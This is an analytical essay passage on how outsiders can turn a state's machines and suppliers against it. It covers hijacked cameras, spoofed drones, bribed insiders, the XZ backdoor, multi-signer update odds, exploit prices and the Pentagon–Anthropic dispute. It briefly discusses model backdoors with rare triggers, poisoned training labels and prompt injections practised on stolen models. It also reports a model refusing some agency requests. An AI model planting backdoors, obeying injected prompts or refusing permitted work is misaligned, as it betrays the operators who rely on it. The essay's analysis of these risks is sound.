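Hackers have used hijacked machines to spy on their owners in several wars. Iranian hackers got into a street camera overlooking Israel's Weizmann Institute shortly before an Iranian missile hit the institute in June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine*. Cameras that the hacking group Team OneFist entered in 2022 helped find targets among Russian aircraft and air defences in Crimea, according to Militarnyi's *Cameras Hacked by Team OneFist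 in 2022 Helped Target Airplanes* (2026). The hackers needed only the view from these cameras, most of which were not guarding anything important.

Outsiders have also disrupted the machines a state uses to defend itself. General Caine said that American space and cyber operations "effectively disrupted communications and sensor networks" at the start of the 2026 war on Iran. Uren (2026) adds in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* that American cyber operations had helped blind Iran's air defences in 2025. Bombs and electronic jamming often accompany such operations, so it is hard to tell how much the hacking contributed.

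This kind of access may not last long once fighting begins. Iran shut down its internet about four hours into the 2026 attacks, and a shutdown can cut off some hackers. Uren doubts that the government was reacting solely to hacking and spying, because it usually responds to unrest this way. Israeli sources told the Financial Times that camera feeds also lose value in wartime, because targets stop following routines and take shelter.

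The diversion of Ukrainian strike drones into NATO countries is the closest case to a machine acting for an outsider. Livingstone (2026) reports in *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* that Lithuania found Russia diverts the drones by broadcasting false satellite navigation signals. Lithuania counted three transmitters of these signals at the start of 2025 and 36 in May 2026. That month, one drone exploded at an oil depot in Latvia.

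The drone's software still follows its original orders, but with a false position. Suppose it is flying to a refinery, and the signals place it 30 kilometres west of where it is. When its reported position matches the refinery's, it is actually 30 kilometres east of it. To send the drone to a particular building, the Russians would need either to know its destination, or to track it and keep adjusting the error. There is no public evidence that they chose the Latvian depot.

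There appears to be no publicly documented case of an outsider hijacking the software of a police or military machine during a conflict and making it attack a target the outsider chose. A government that suffered such an attack might conceal it. The attack would also be harder than copying a camera's footage, because the hijacker would need to control both the machine's movement and its weapons until it fired. Many armed drones give a hijacker little opportunity to do this, because either a human pilot steers them by video or they fly to fixed coordinates with no command link to seize.

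## Engineers, contractors and update signers as targets

The people who write a drone or camera's software, train its model and sign its updates can be bribed, even though the machine can't. An outsider who can't hack into the maker's systems can try to pay someone who already has access. There are far fewer of these people than soldiers in an army, and some of them can affect every machine in the fleet.

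### What each person could change alone

An insider's value to an outsider depends on what he can do without anyone else's agreement. The table assumes that nobody checks his work.

| Person | What he could change alone | What it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Worker who labels training images | Some of the labels, to poison the data | Machines whose model learns from those images |
| Engineer who trains the model | The training data or the finished model | Every machine that runs the model |
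| Programmer | The source code | Every machine that installs the next update |
| Administrator of the build server | The finished program, leaving the source code as it was | The same machines |
| Holder of the signing key | Approval for any program | The whole fleet |
| Support contractor with remote access | Settings, accounts and logs | The customers he supports |
| Administrator of the watch list | Whom the cameras look for | One police force |
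| Head of security | The investigation of a leak | Whoever is under suspicion, including himself |

The key holder has the most direct power, but an outsider may not need his cooperation. If a programmer hides a flaw in an update well enough, an honest key holder will sign the update.

The three best-documented recent cases of insider access did not involve enforcement systems. They concerned bank payments, hacking tools and a compression program.

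### A login sold in São Paulo

In March 2025 a stranger in a São Paulo bar approached a man who worked for C&M Software, a company that connected Brazilian banks to the instant payment system Pix. According to the security firm Apura Cyber Intelligence (2025), the man sold his login for nearly $1,000. In May he received about $2,000 more for entering commands that gave the thieves remote access to C&M's systems. Greig puts the total he received at about $2,700 in *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*. Police say he confessed.

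Apura Cyber Intelligence calls him a junior developer, while Correio Braziliense's *O maior ataque hacker da história do país* (2025) describes him as an outsourced IT operator.

The thieves began at 2:03 a.m. on 30 June. In five hours they made 166 transfers from the reserve account of one institution, BMP Money Plus, and took 541 million reais (about $97 million). Two other institutions told police they had lost a combined total of about $28 million. BMP learned of the theft at 4 a.m., when someone at another bank phoned about a transfer of $3.3 million.

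One login was worth this much because banks generally shared their signing keys with providers such as C&M. A bank signs each payment order with a secret key, much as a software maker signs an update. Apura Cyber Intelligence thinks the thieves reached these keys and could therefore sign orders in several banks' names. The central payment system checked the signatures and paid, because it leaves the banks to check whether a payment is genuine. BTW Media cautions that no final public report traces every step. C&M denies that its software had a flaw and says some clients had not switched on all the available controls.

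Brazil's central bank then limited what a stolen key could do by capping transfers at 15,000 reais, about $2,800, for institutions that connect through an outside provider. Under that cap, a theft as large as BMP's would take about 36,000 transfers. According to Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2025), an institution could avoid the cap if its provider had completed a new accreditation process and an independent auditor confirmed, mainly, that the institution did not share its signing keys with the provider and checked each transaction before signing.

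Police forces that left their keys with one contractor would be exposed in the same way as the banks. But the theft took more than $2,700. Apura Cyber Intelligence thinks the group had at least five members, planned for months and knew the payment system well.

### The manager who sold hacking tools

Peter Williams worked at Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant makes exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to break into a device, and sells them to the US government and its allies. In April 2022 Williams, on his own initiative, used a false name to contact Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*.

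Over three years he sold the broker eight exploit components under contracts worth more than $4 million, of which he collected about $1.3 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

The broker could check that the exploit worked before paying in full, a protection that a foreign service lacks when it bribes an officer before an invasion. It agreed to pay $240,000 for the first component and more after that check. It also offered to pay for updates, so Williams could earn more by keeping the product working.

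Williams had few of the obvious signs of a security risk. He had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, and Trenchant paid him more than $775,000 in 2024. He had "super user" access to the company's secure network, which was not connected to the internet, and he copied the code from it onto a portable device. In October 2024 the FBI warned Trenchant that some of its code had reached a foreign broker. Williams, by then general manager, oversaw the company's investigation. Uren (2025) notes in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* that Williams also fired a subordinate over the leak. The subordinate said he had never had access to the stolen exploits.

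Williams sold ways to break into devices and did not tamper with any machine himself. Prosecutors said his tools could have given a buyer access to millions of devices, but they have not publicly identified the products the tools attacked. *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports that iPhone hacking tools probably built by L3Harris reached Russian spies and Chinese criminals. It is unclear whether those tools included Williams's components.

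### The volunteer who took over XZ Utils

An outsider can also become an insider by doing useful work. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless improvement to XZ Utils, a free compression program included in many Linux systems. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reports that in 2022 people who were probably invented began to complain that the project was moving too slowly. One wrote, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Lasse Collin, who ran the project, replied that it was an unpaid hobby and that he had long-term mental health issues.

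Tan became a co-maintainer and could add code without anyone else's approval, according to The Intercept (2024). In February 2024 Tan hid a backdoor in what looked like test files, then published a release with a script that activated it. The script was not in the public source code. The backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected servers without logging in.

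A Microsoft developer discovered the backdoor in late March because remote logins were using an unusual amount of processing power. It had reached test versions of the Linux systems Debian and Fedora, but there is no sign that anyone used it. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) found malicious code in only eight of Tan's contributions. Most of the others were documentation and translations. They warn that language models could help an attacker build a reputation like Tan's more easily.

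No one is known to have paid a bribe, and a background check on a manufacturer's staff would not have found Tan, who did not work for a manufacturer. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). A police camera that runs Linux may also contain code from volunteers whom neither its maker nor the government has met.

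### Spying on AI laboratories

Staff at AI laboratories are potential targets too, since armies often adapt public models for their own use. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. Constantin (2026) reports in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that FBI agents and counterintelligence prosecutors are working on the case, but nobody has alleged a motive or said that a foreign government directed the engineer. OpenAI says it lost no model files or source code. No plea has been reported.

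A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets and of economic espionage. In August 2026 the judge upheld the theft verdict but overturned the espionage convictions, because the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing the remaining conviction.

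The alleged link to a government is clearer in the case of a Russian man whom a grand jury indicted in November 2026. He allegedly gathered information for Moscow about the employees of an unnamed Silicon Valley technology and defence company. A foreign service could use such information to work out whom to bribe or blackmail. Quinn (2026), in *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm*, reports that his alleged recruiters contacted him through the messaging app Telegram. American intelligence also warned that month that China was using hacking and honey traps, in which an agent seduces a target, to obtain AI and chip technology, according to The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026).

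These cases concern the theft of information, and none involves a claim that an insider altered a model. Theft can still help an outsider turn machines, because someone with a stolen copy of a model can practise prompt injections and adversarial inputs on it in private.

Copying a model's abilities may not require an insider. Rozen and Vicens (2026), in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*, report that the US has accused Chinese companies of using distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation gives the copier a rival model but no control over the original.

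### How many people must agree

A maker can limit what any one insider can do by requiring several people to sign each update. Suppose an outsider offers a bribe to every person whose signature is required, and each accepts with probability 0.05, independently of the others. If the maker requires one signature, the outsider has a 1 in 20 chance of getting a malicious update approved. If it requires three, all three signers must accept, so the chance is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000.

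The outsider may instead want to block an update, for example one that repairs a flaw he is using. The best rule for preventing malicious updates is not the best one for getting repairs through:

| Who must sign | Chance of approving a malicious update | Chance of blocking a repair |
|---|---|---|
| One particular person | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of 20 people | 64% | Almost none |
| All of three people | 0.0125% (1 in 8,000) | 14% |
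| Any three of five people | 0.12% (about 1 in 860) | 0.12% |

Letting any one of 20 engineers release an update is convenient, but it gives an outsider 20 chances to find someone who will take a bribe. If three people must all sign each update, a malicious one is very unlikely to be released, but any one of them can hold up a repair.

Requiring any three of five signers is a compromise, and it also makes absences less of a problem than requiring three named signers. If each signer has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, three named signers will all be available 73 percent of the time, while at least three of five will be available 99 percent of the time.

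### What makes signers fail together

The figure of 1 in 8,000 depends on the signers deciding independently. The belief that the government was about to fall broke the Afghan army, and a similar belief could also affect three engineers with a signing key. Suppose the signers always refuse in normal times, but each has a 50 percent chance of accepting when the government seems about to fall. If there is a 10 percent chance of such a crisis, each signer still accepts 5 percent of the time on average, but the chance that all three accept is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 80, which is a hundred times higher.

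A manager shared by all three signers can have a similar effect. If an outsider has a 2 percent chance of turning a manager who can choose or pressure all three, the chance of a malicious update rises to about 1 in 50. Williams supervised the search for the leak he had caused, which shows how much a manager can do to protect himself.

Signers who rely on one build server may all approve the same malicious program without taking a bribe, as SolarWinds did when it signed its compromised software. If an outsider has a 5 percent chance of getting into the server, the chance of success stays at about 5 percent however many honest people sign what it produces. Each signer could compare the program with a separately built copy, but these comparisons aren't always simple. Przymus and Durieux note that release files normally differ from the public source code for innocent reasons, which helped to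 hide the extra script Jia Tan added to XZ Utils.

Emergency override keys are another weak point. A maker may let one person release an urgent repair when the usual signers are unavailable. If that person is as likely to take a bribe as any one signer, the outsider's chance of success returns to about 1 in 20. If the override requires two people, the chance falls to about 1 in 380.

Storing separate keys together also makes them less independent. Each Brazilian bank had its own key, but thieves who got into C&M did not have to break into each bank. Signers therefore need to keep their keys apart, and preferably work for different managers or organisations. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* also recommends a public log of every signature. A log cannot stop bribed signers from approving a bad update, but it makes the approval harder to hide.

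### Vetting engineers instead of an army

A government can check a few hundred engineers much more thoroughly than it can check an army. With $20 million, it could spend $200 on each of 100,000 soldiers or about $67,000 on each of 300 engineers. The larger sum would pay for repeated interviews, financial checks and monitoring of what each engineer does on the network.

But one corrupt engineer may do far more damage than one corrupt soldier. If one person in a thousand would accept an outsider's offer, the army has about 100 such people, and most of them could do little on their own. At the same rate, the chance that at least one of the 300 engineers would accept is 26 percent. Vetting that halves each engineer's probability of accepting lowers this only to 14 percent. If any engineer can change the whole fleet alone, that is still a serious risk, so the government needs multi-person approval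 as well as vetting.

A small group is also easier for an outsider to study. With $3 million, he could offer each of the 100,000 soldiers $30 or each of the 300 engineers $10,000. He could also offer the whole sum to one engineer with debts.

Vetting is least effective against people who change after they pass. Williams told the court that he had depression, burnout and money troubles when he decided to sell the exploits, though he accepted that depression and burnout had not caused his crimes. Prosecutors said he simply wanted a more luxurious life. Uren expects governments to demand better personnel security from contractors, but thinks their agencies' needs differ too much for them to bring all this work in-house.

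The government may not know everyone it needs to vet, either. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) summarises a 2025 meeting on government software, where participants said that buyers of commercial software have to trust the vendor, while buyers of open-source software have to trust the code and the process that delivered it. A list of 300 engineers at the maker would leave out a contractor like the one in São Paulo, and a volunteer like Jia Tan might appear on it only under a false name.

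## Suppliers that keep control of what they sell

A manufacturer that keeps control of the equipment it sells can use that control against the buyer, or its government can order it to, even if all its engineers are honest. A ruler who pays soldiers through a contractor runs a similar risk.

How much warning the buyer gets depends on what the supplier controls. The times in this table are rough estimates.

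| What the supplier does | How fast it works | Would the buyer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts the machine down remotely | Seconds or minutes, if the machine is connected | At once, though it may look like a fault or a hack |
| Refuses parts or repairs | Weeks or months, as stocks run out | Yes, when orders don't arrive |
| Refuses software updates | Months or years | Yes |
| Withholds mission data, such as details of enemy radars | Days in a war, longer in peacetime | Yes, unless the supplier sends incomplete data instead |
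| Withdraws a cloud service | Minutes | At once |
| Changes how a model behaves | At once on the supplier's servers, otherwise when the buyer installs a new version | Possibly not |

### The F-35 "kill switch" dispute

In March 2025, after President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine, newspapers across Europe asked whether the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. Belgium's defence chief said he had no indication that this was possible, and the Swiss defence ministry denied it outright, according to TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*. Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’* reports the same denial from the Pentagon office that runs the programme. There is no public evidence that the jets have a kill switch.

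The United States could still make the jets much less useful. Before a mission, an F-35 loads a mission data file that helps it recognise enemy radars and missiles and plot a route where they are least likely to detect it. During a war, these files need fast, frequent updates. Australia, Canada and Britain rely on a 90-person team at an American air base to produce theirs, according to The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025). American policy also bars foreign operators from running their own tests outside the continental United States. Britain asked for its own laboratory, but the United States refused in 2009, the aviation writer Bill Sweetman said in a post quoted by TWZ.

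Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that F-35s without software updates could fly, but that enemy air defences would be much more likely to shoot them down. She also expected a shortage of parts and American maintenance staff to ground them before long. Many of the electronic components are sealed, and buyers have to send them back to designated facilities for repair.

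Suppose an air force has 40 working jets, and each month a tenth of those still flying are grounded for lack of an American part. It would have 21 left after six months and 11 after a year. A stock of spare parts would delay this decline, but it would not replace the mission data, which the pilots would need in the first days of a war.

Israel negotiated more independence than any other F-35 buyer. It can operate its jets outside the American logistics network, install its own software and do major maintenance itself, though it still needs parts from abroad. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme, mainly for buying Russian air defence missiles, and blocked the delivery of jets Turkey had already paid for.

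A supplier that uses its leverage may lose customers, as a mercenary company does if it betrays a client. In March 2025 Canada, which had planned to buy nearly 90 F-35s, said it was reconsidering all but the first 16. Portugal was also reconsidering which fighter to buy.

Justin Bronk, an air power specialist, argues in RUSI's *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps* that the dependence is real but that Europeans have bigger worries. If the United States cut off an ally's jets during a war, it would be trying to stop that ally from defending itself. Almost every NATO member would then have worse problems than its jets, because it also relies on American forces to destroy enemy air defences and resupply it with munitions.

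### Withdrawing intelligence and cloud services

The United States also stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed the pause on 5 March. Washington lifted it on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. The satellite company Maxar said that the US government had also suspended Ukraine's access to images provided through an American government programme.

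A rocket launcher still works without this intelligence, but its crew may not know where to aim. That month, Russian troops retook much of the territory Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. They had been gaining ground there before the pause, so it is hard to tell how much the pause helped them.

Companies can withdraw services on their own initiative too. In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. In September Microsoft disabled some of the storage and AI services that a unit of Israel's defence ministry was using. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and that its review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft said the review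 had examined its own business records and not the customer's data.

According to The Guardian, Unit 8200 moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the August report, so it may have lost little when Microsoft acted. A supplier that wanted to cripple the unit would have cut it off without warning.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Unlike the loss of a cloud service, a change in a model's behaviour may go unnoticed by the customer. The Pentagon raised this danger in its dispute with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024.

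Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. In March Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which excluded it from certain military contracts.

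That month, the government told a California court that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war if the company thought the military was crossing its "red lines", according to eNCA's *US govt says Anthropic AI an 'unacceptable risk' to military*. Anthropic replied in an April filing that it could not monitor, control or shut down its models once the Pentagon had deployed them in classified settings, and that the Pentagon could test them beforehand, according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

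Judge Rita Lin found in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government did not rebut Anthropic's technical account. A deployed copy of Claude does not change, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. The government first argued that Anthropic might interfere with a model in use, but within a week it was arguing instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" new version.

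Testing gives only limited protection against a supplier's backdoor, because one with a rare trigger can go undetected. Any AI supplier could plant one, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" models. The government said it could not trust Anthropic in particular, partly because the company had criticised it in the press.

The government also cited two incidents. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon official who had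 negotiated with Anthropic took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon the company did not object to the use.

Two courts have ruled on the designations, one for each law:

| Date (2026) | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in California | Temporarily blocked the designation under a defence procurement law |
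| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under a 2018 supply chain law |
| 27 August | District court in California | Set aside the designation under the defence procurement law |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

Judge Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The appeals court disagreed, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. In April, the appeals court had been reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

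The two laws also define the risk differently. The defence procurement law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. The majority held that the company's motives did not matter. It also thought the lack of a kill switch did not settle the question, because the Pentagon would keep needing new versions and, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

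Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law requires intentional subversion and deception. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to different threats. On the other side, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

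Neither ruling is likely to be final. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling.

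### When a government uses the supplier

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, cutting off its customers. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to 12 June and says the models returned on 1 July. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* dates the order to 21 June. It calls the action rushed and legally dubious, partly because the government used export controls to stop Americans from using an American model inside the United States.

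No police or military system is known to have failed as a result. But a foreign police force that relied on one of these models through Anthropic's servers would have lost access, even if it had followed all of Anthropic's terms. Such a buyer has to consider what the US government might order as well as what the company might do.

### What independence costs

The most direct protection against a sudden cut-off is local hosting, or running the software on the buyer's own computers. The buyer has to pay for the computers and for staff to maintain and secure them. It also still depends on the supplier for new versions. If the supplier refuses, the old version keeps working but gradually falls behind the software the buyer's enemies use.

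Escrow can help if the supplier stops providing support. The supplier deposits its source code or model file with a third party, who releases it to the buyer under agreed conditions. The buyer then needs people who can use it, perhaps on the scale of the 90-person team that prepares F-35 mission data for three countries. The deposit also creates another copy that could be stolen. If the third party is in the supplier's country, that country's government may forbid the release when the buyer needs it.

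Buying from several suppliers makes a total loss less likely but a partial loss more likely. Suppose a government splits its drones equally between two makers, and each has a 10 percent chance of cutting it off during a war. If the makers decide independently, the chance of losing all the drones falls from 10 to 1 percent, but the chance of losing at least half rises to 19 percent. If both makers are American and would cut off the buyer only on Washington's orders, the chance of losing everything is still 10 percent. The government also has to pay for two sets of parts and training.

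A country that builds its own weapons does not need a foreign supplier, but few countries can afford to build advanced ones. The Swiss defence ministry considers complete independence neither realistic nor economically viable. Bronk thinks that replacing all of Europe's American-made or American-dependent weapons within a decade would be almost impossible. Turkey's own stealth fighter, the Kaan, first flew in 2024, five years after Turkey was expelled from the F-35 programme.

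A domestic supplier can also refuse its government's terms, as Anthropic did, but the government has more power over it than over a foreign supplier. Before designating Anthropic a risk, Hegseth threatened to make it provide Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

### When leverage amounts to turning

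A supplier that states its conditions before a sale, and openly stops serving a customer who breaks them, has not turned the customer's enforcers, because the customer could have rejected the terms or bought elsewhere. Usage policies like Anthropic's are common among AI vendors, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Microsoft's action also fits this description, assuming the Israeli unit had broken terms it had accepted.

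A supplier might instead secretly change what a machine does, by leaving an enemy radar out of an ally's mission data or training a model to overlook certain vehicles. The machine would then serve an outsider while its owner still trusted it. Israel relied on similar concealment when it sold Hezbollah the tampered pagers.

The American pause in intelligence sharing is harder to classify, but it was closer to putting pressure on Ukraine's government than to turning its enforcers. The pause did resemble getting Ukraine's forces to stand aside, because it made them less effective at a time Washington chose. However, the government knew what it had lost and could decide how to respond, and its soldiers and weapons still followed its orders. If a supplier instead grounded an ally's jets on the morning of an invasion to help the invader, the effect would be much the same as bribing the pilots to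 stay at home.

Whether a supplier helps turn a state's enforcers doesn't depend on whether it acts lawfully. A company that openly refuses to deliver parts may be breaking its contract, but it has not taken control of anything. If a government lawfully orders a company to put a backdoor in the cameras it exports, the company is still helping to turn another state's enforcers. Henderson usefully distinguishes deception from a contractor's "honest and upfront" restrictions. But an open refusal in the middle of an operation can do as much harm as sabotage, which is why the Pentagon wanted the restrictions removed in advance.

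## Cost per enforcer turned

The *cost per enforcer turned* is the expected cost of an operation divided by the average number of enforcers it turns. A supplier already has a way into the machines it has sold. Other outsiders must pay to gain access to machines or to bribe or recruit people.

### Two cost formulas

An outsider who bribes *m* people spends about

*m* × (*b* + *s*)

where *b* is the bribe and *s* is the cost of finding and handling each person. The cost per person is therefore *b* + *s*, however many he bribes. If some people refuse, he still pays *s* for them. Suppose he offers $150, spends $100 on each approach, and 30 percent of people accept. Each person he turns then costs $150 plus $100 ÷ 0.3, or about $483.

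For a fleet of *N* machines, let *F* be the cost of one attempt, *π* the chance that it works, and *f* the share of the fleet it reaches if it does. The expected cost per machine is

*F* / (*π* × *f* × *N*)

Most of *F* is spent on work the outsider does only once, such as finding a flaw and writing a program to use it. Doubling the fleet therefore halves the cost per machine, whereas his total spending on bribes rises in proportion to the number of soldiers he needs.

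Most of the inputs in the following example are assumptions:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in the fleet, *N* | 10,000 | Assumed |
| Cost of an attempt, *F* | $5 million | Assumed |
| Chance that it works, *π* | 0.25 | Assumed |
| Share of the fleet reached, *f* | 0.8 | Assumed |
| Small bribe | $150 | The Taliban's offer in Kandahar, as a police commander recalled it |
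| Large bribe | $20,000 | Assumed |
| Handling cost, *s* | $0 | Left out for simplicity |

On average the attack turns 2,000 machines at $2,500 each, about 17 times the $150 Afghan bribe and an eighth of the $20,000 one. The cost per machine depends heavily on fleet size. With the other inputs unchanged, hacking is cheaper than $20,000 bribes if the fleet has more than 1,250 machines, but cheaper than $150 bribes only if it has more than about 167,000.

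If the government splits its orders equally among four suppliers whose machines share no flaws, one attempt reaches at most a quarter of the fleet. *f* falls to 0.2, and the cost per machine rises to $10,000.

Bribing an insider can be far cheaper. Suppose the outsider pays $2,760, roughly what the worker in São Paulo received for his login, for a 10 percent chance of reaching 80 percent of the fleet. That works out to about $3.45 per machine reached, on average. The bribe is only part of the cost, but even if the whole operation cost $500,000, each machine would cost $625, still much less than in the original example.

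### What exploits sell for

Published prices offer a rough check on the assumed $5 million. Brokers buy zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the maker does not yet know about. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compiles price lists that were public in early 2026, including one from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates. Prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest whose organisers report the flaws to the makers, are a second source. The 2025 camera prize comes from Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (2025). The last column shows each price divided by 2,000, the average number of machines that the attack in the example turns.

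| Target | Price of the exploit | Kind of price | Per machine turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by its owner | $5–7 million | Broker's offer | $2,500–3,500 |
| Windows computer, with no action by its owner | $1 million | Broker's offer | $500 |
| Cisco or Fortinet network equipment | $100,000 | Broker's offer | $50 |
| Ubiquiti network equipment | $50,000 | Broker's offer | $25 |
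| Ubiquiti AI Pro surveillance device | $30,000 | Prize, 2025 | $15 |
| Lorex camera | $3,000–5,000 | Prize, 2024 | $1.50–2.50 |

$5 million is a realistic price for a phone exploit alone, but it looks much too high for ordinary cameras. At Pwn2Own in October 2026, contestants won $1,262,000 for 98 zero-days in products such as phones, printers and AI coding agents (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*). That is an average of about $12,900 each.

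At the other extreme, Operation Zero, the Russian broker that bought Peter Williams's exploits, has offered up to $20 million for a full set of phone exploits, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025) reports an offer of the same size for a way to hack any smartphone by text message. If *F* were $20 million, each machine in the example would cost $10,000.

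These figures are limited evidence about *F*. An advertised offer is not a sale, and prizes are lower than brokers' prices partly because the winners get public credit and know that the maker will repair the flaw. TrendAI estimates that brokers pay roughly two to five times as much as Pwn2Own for flaws in small office routers, and 20 to 40 times as much for flaws in phones.

The exploit is also only part of the cost. An outsider who has a working camera exploit may still have to get into the private network that connects the cameras, then write software to control them and keep it hidden. None of these price lists covers armed drones or police robots, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of turning a machine that can use force.

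An attack may reach less of the fleet than the assumed 80 percent. Schneier (2010) notes in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that the Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of its more than one billion possible victims. Many of the others had current antivirus software or were on well-protected networks. If an attack reached only 1 percent of the fleet, each compromised machine would cost $200,000. But police cameras under one administrator are probably much more alike than the world's personal computers, and a malicious signed update could reach nearly all of them.

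AI is making flaws cheaper to find. The security company Xint had publicly available models search for a critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the models could not find the flaw in May 2026, but finding it cost $43 in July and $4 in September. The test involved only one flaw, and Xint sells this kind of search.

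AI also helps with the harder step of turning a flaw into a working attack. Another company, XBOW, used a public OpenAI model to combine three Chrome flaws into a working attack on Windows computers in six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). Google has since fixed all three flaws.

### Why the average misleads

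An outsider planning a coup or an invasion may care less about the average cost per enforcer than about turning enough of them. Suppose he needs 6,000 of 10,000 guards to stand aside. He offers each one $150, and each accepts independently with probability 0.3. On average 3,000 accept, and the number will rarely differ from this by more than about 100. The chance that 6,000 accept is less than 1 in 10^800, so he would spend about $450,000 without turning enough guards.

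Suppose machines replace the guards, and he has a 30 percent chance of finding a shared flaw that lets him turn 80 percent of them. On average he turns 2,400 machines, fewer than the 3,000 guards who took the bribe. But if he finds the flaw, he turns 8,000, which is more than enough.

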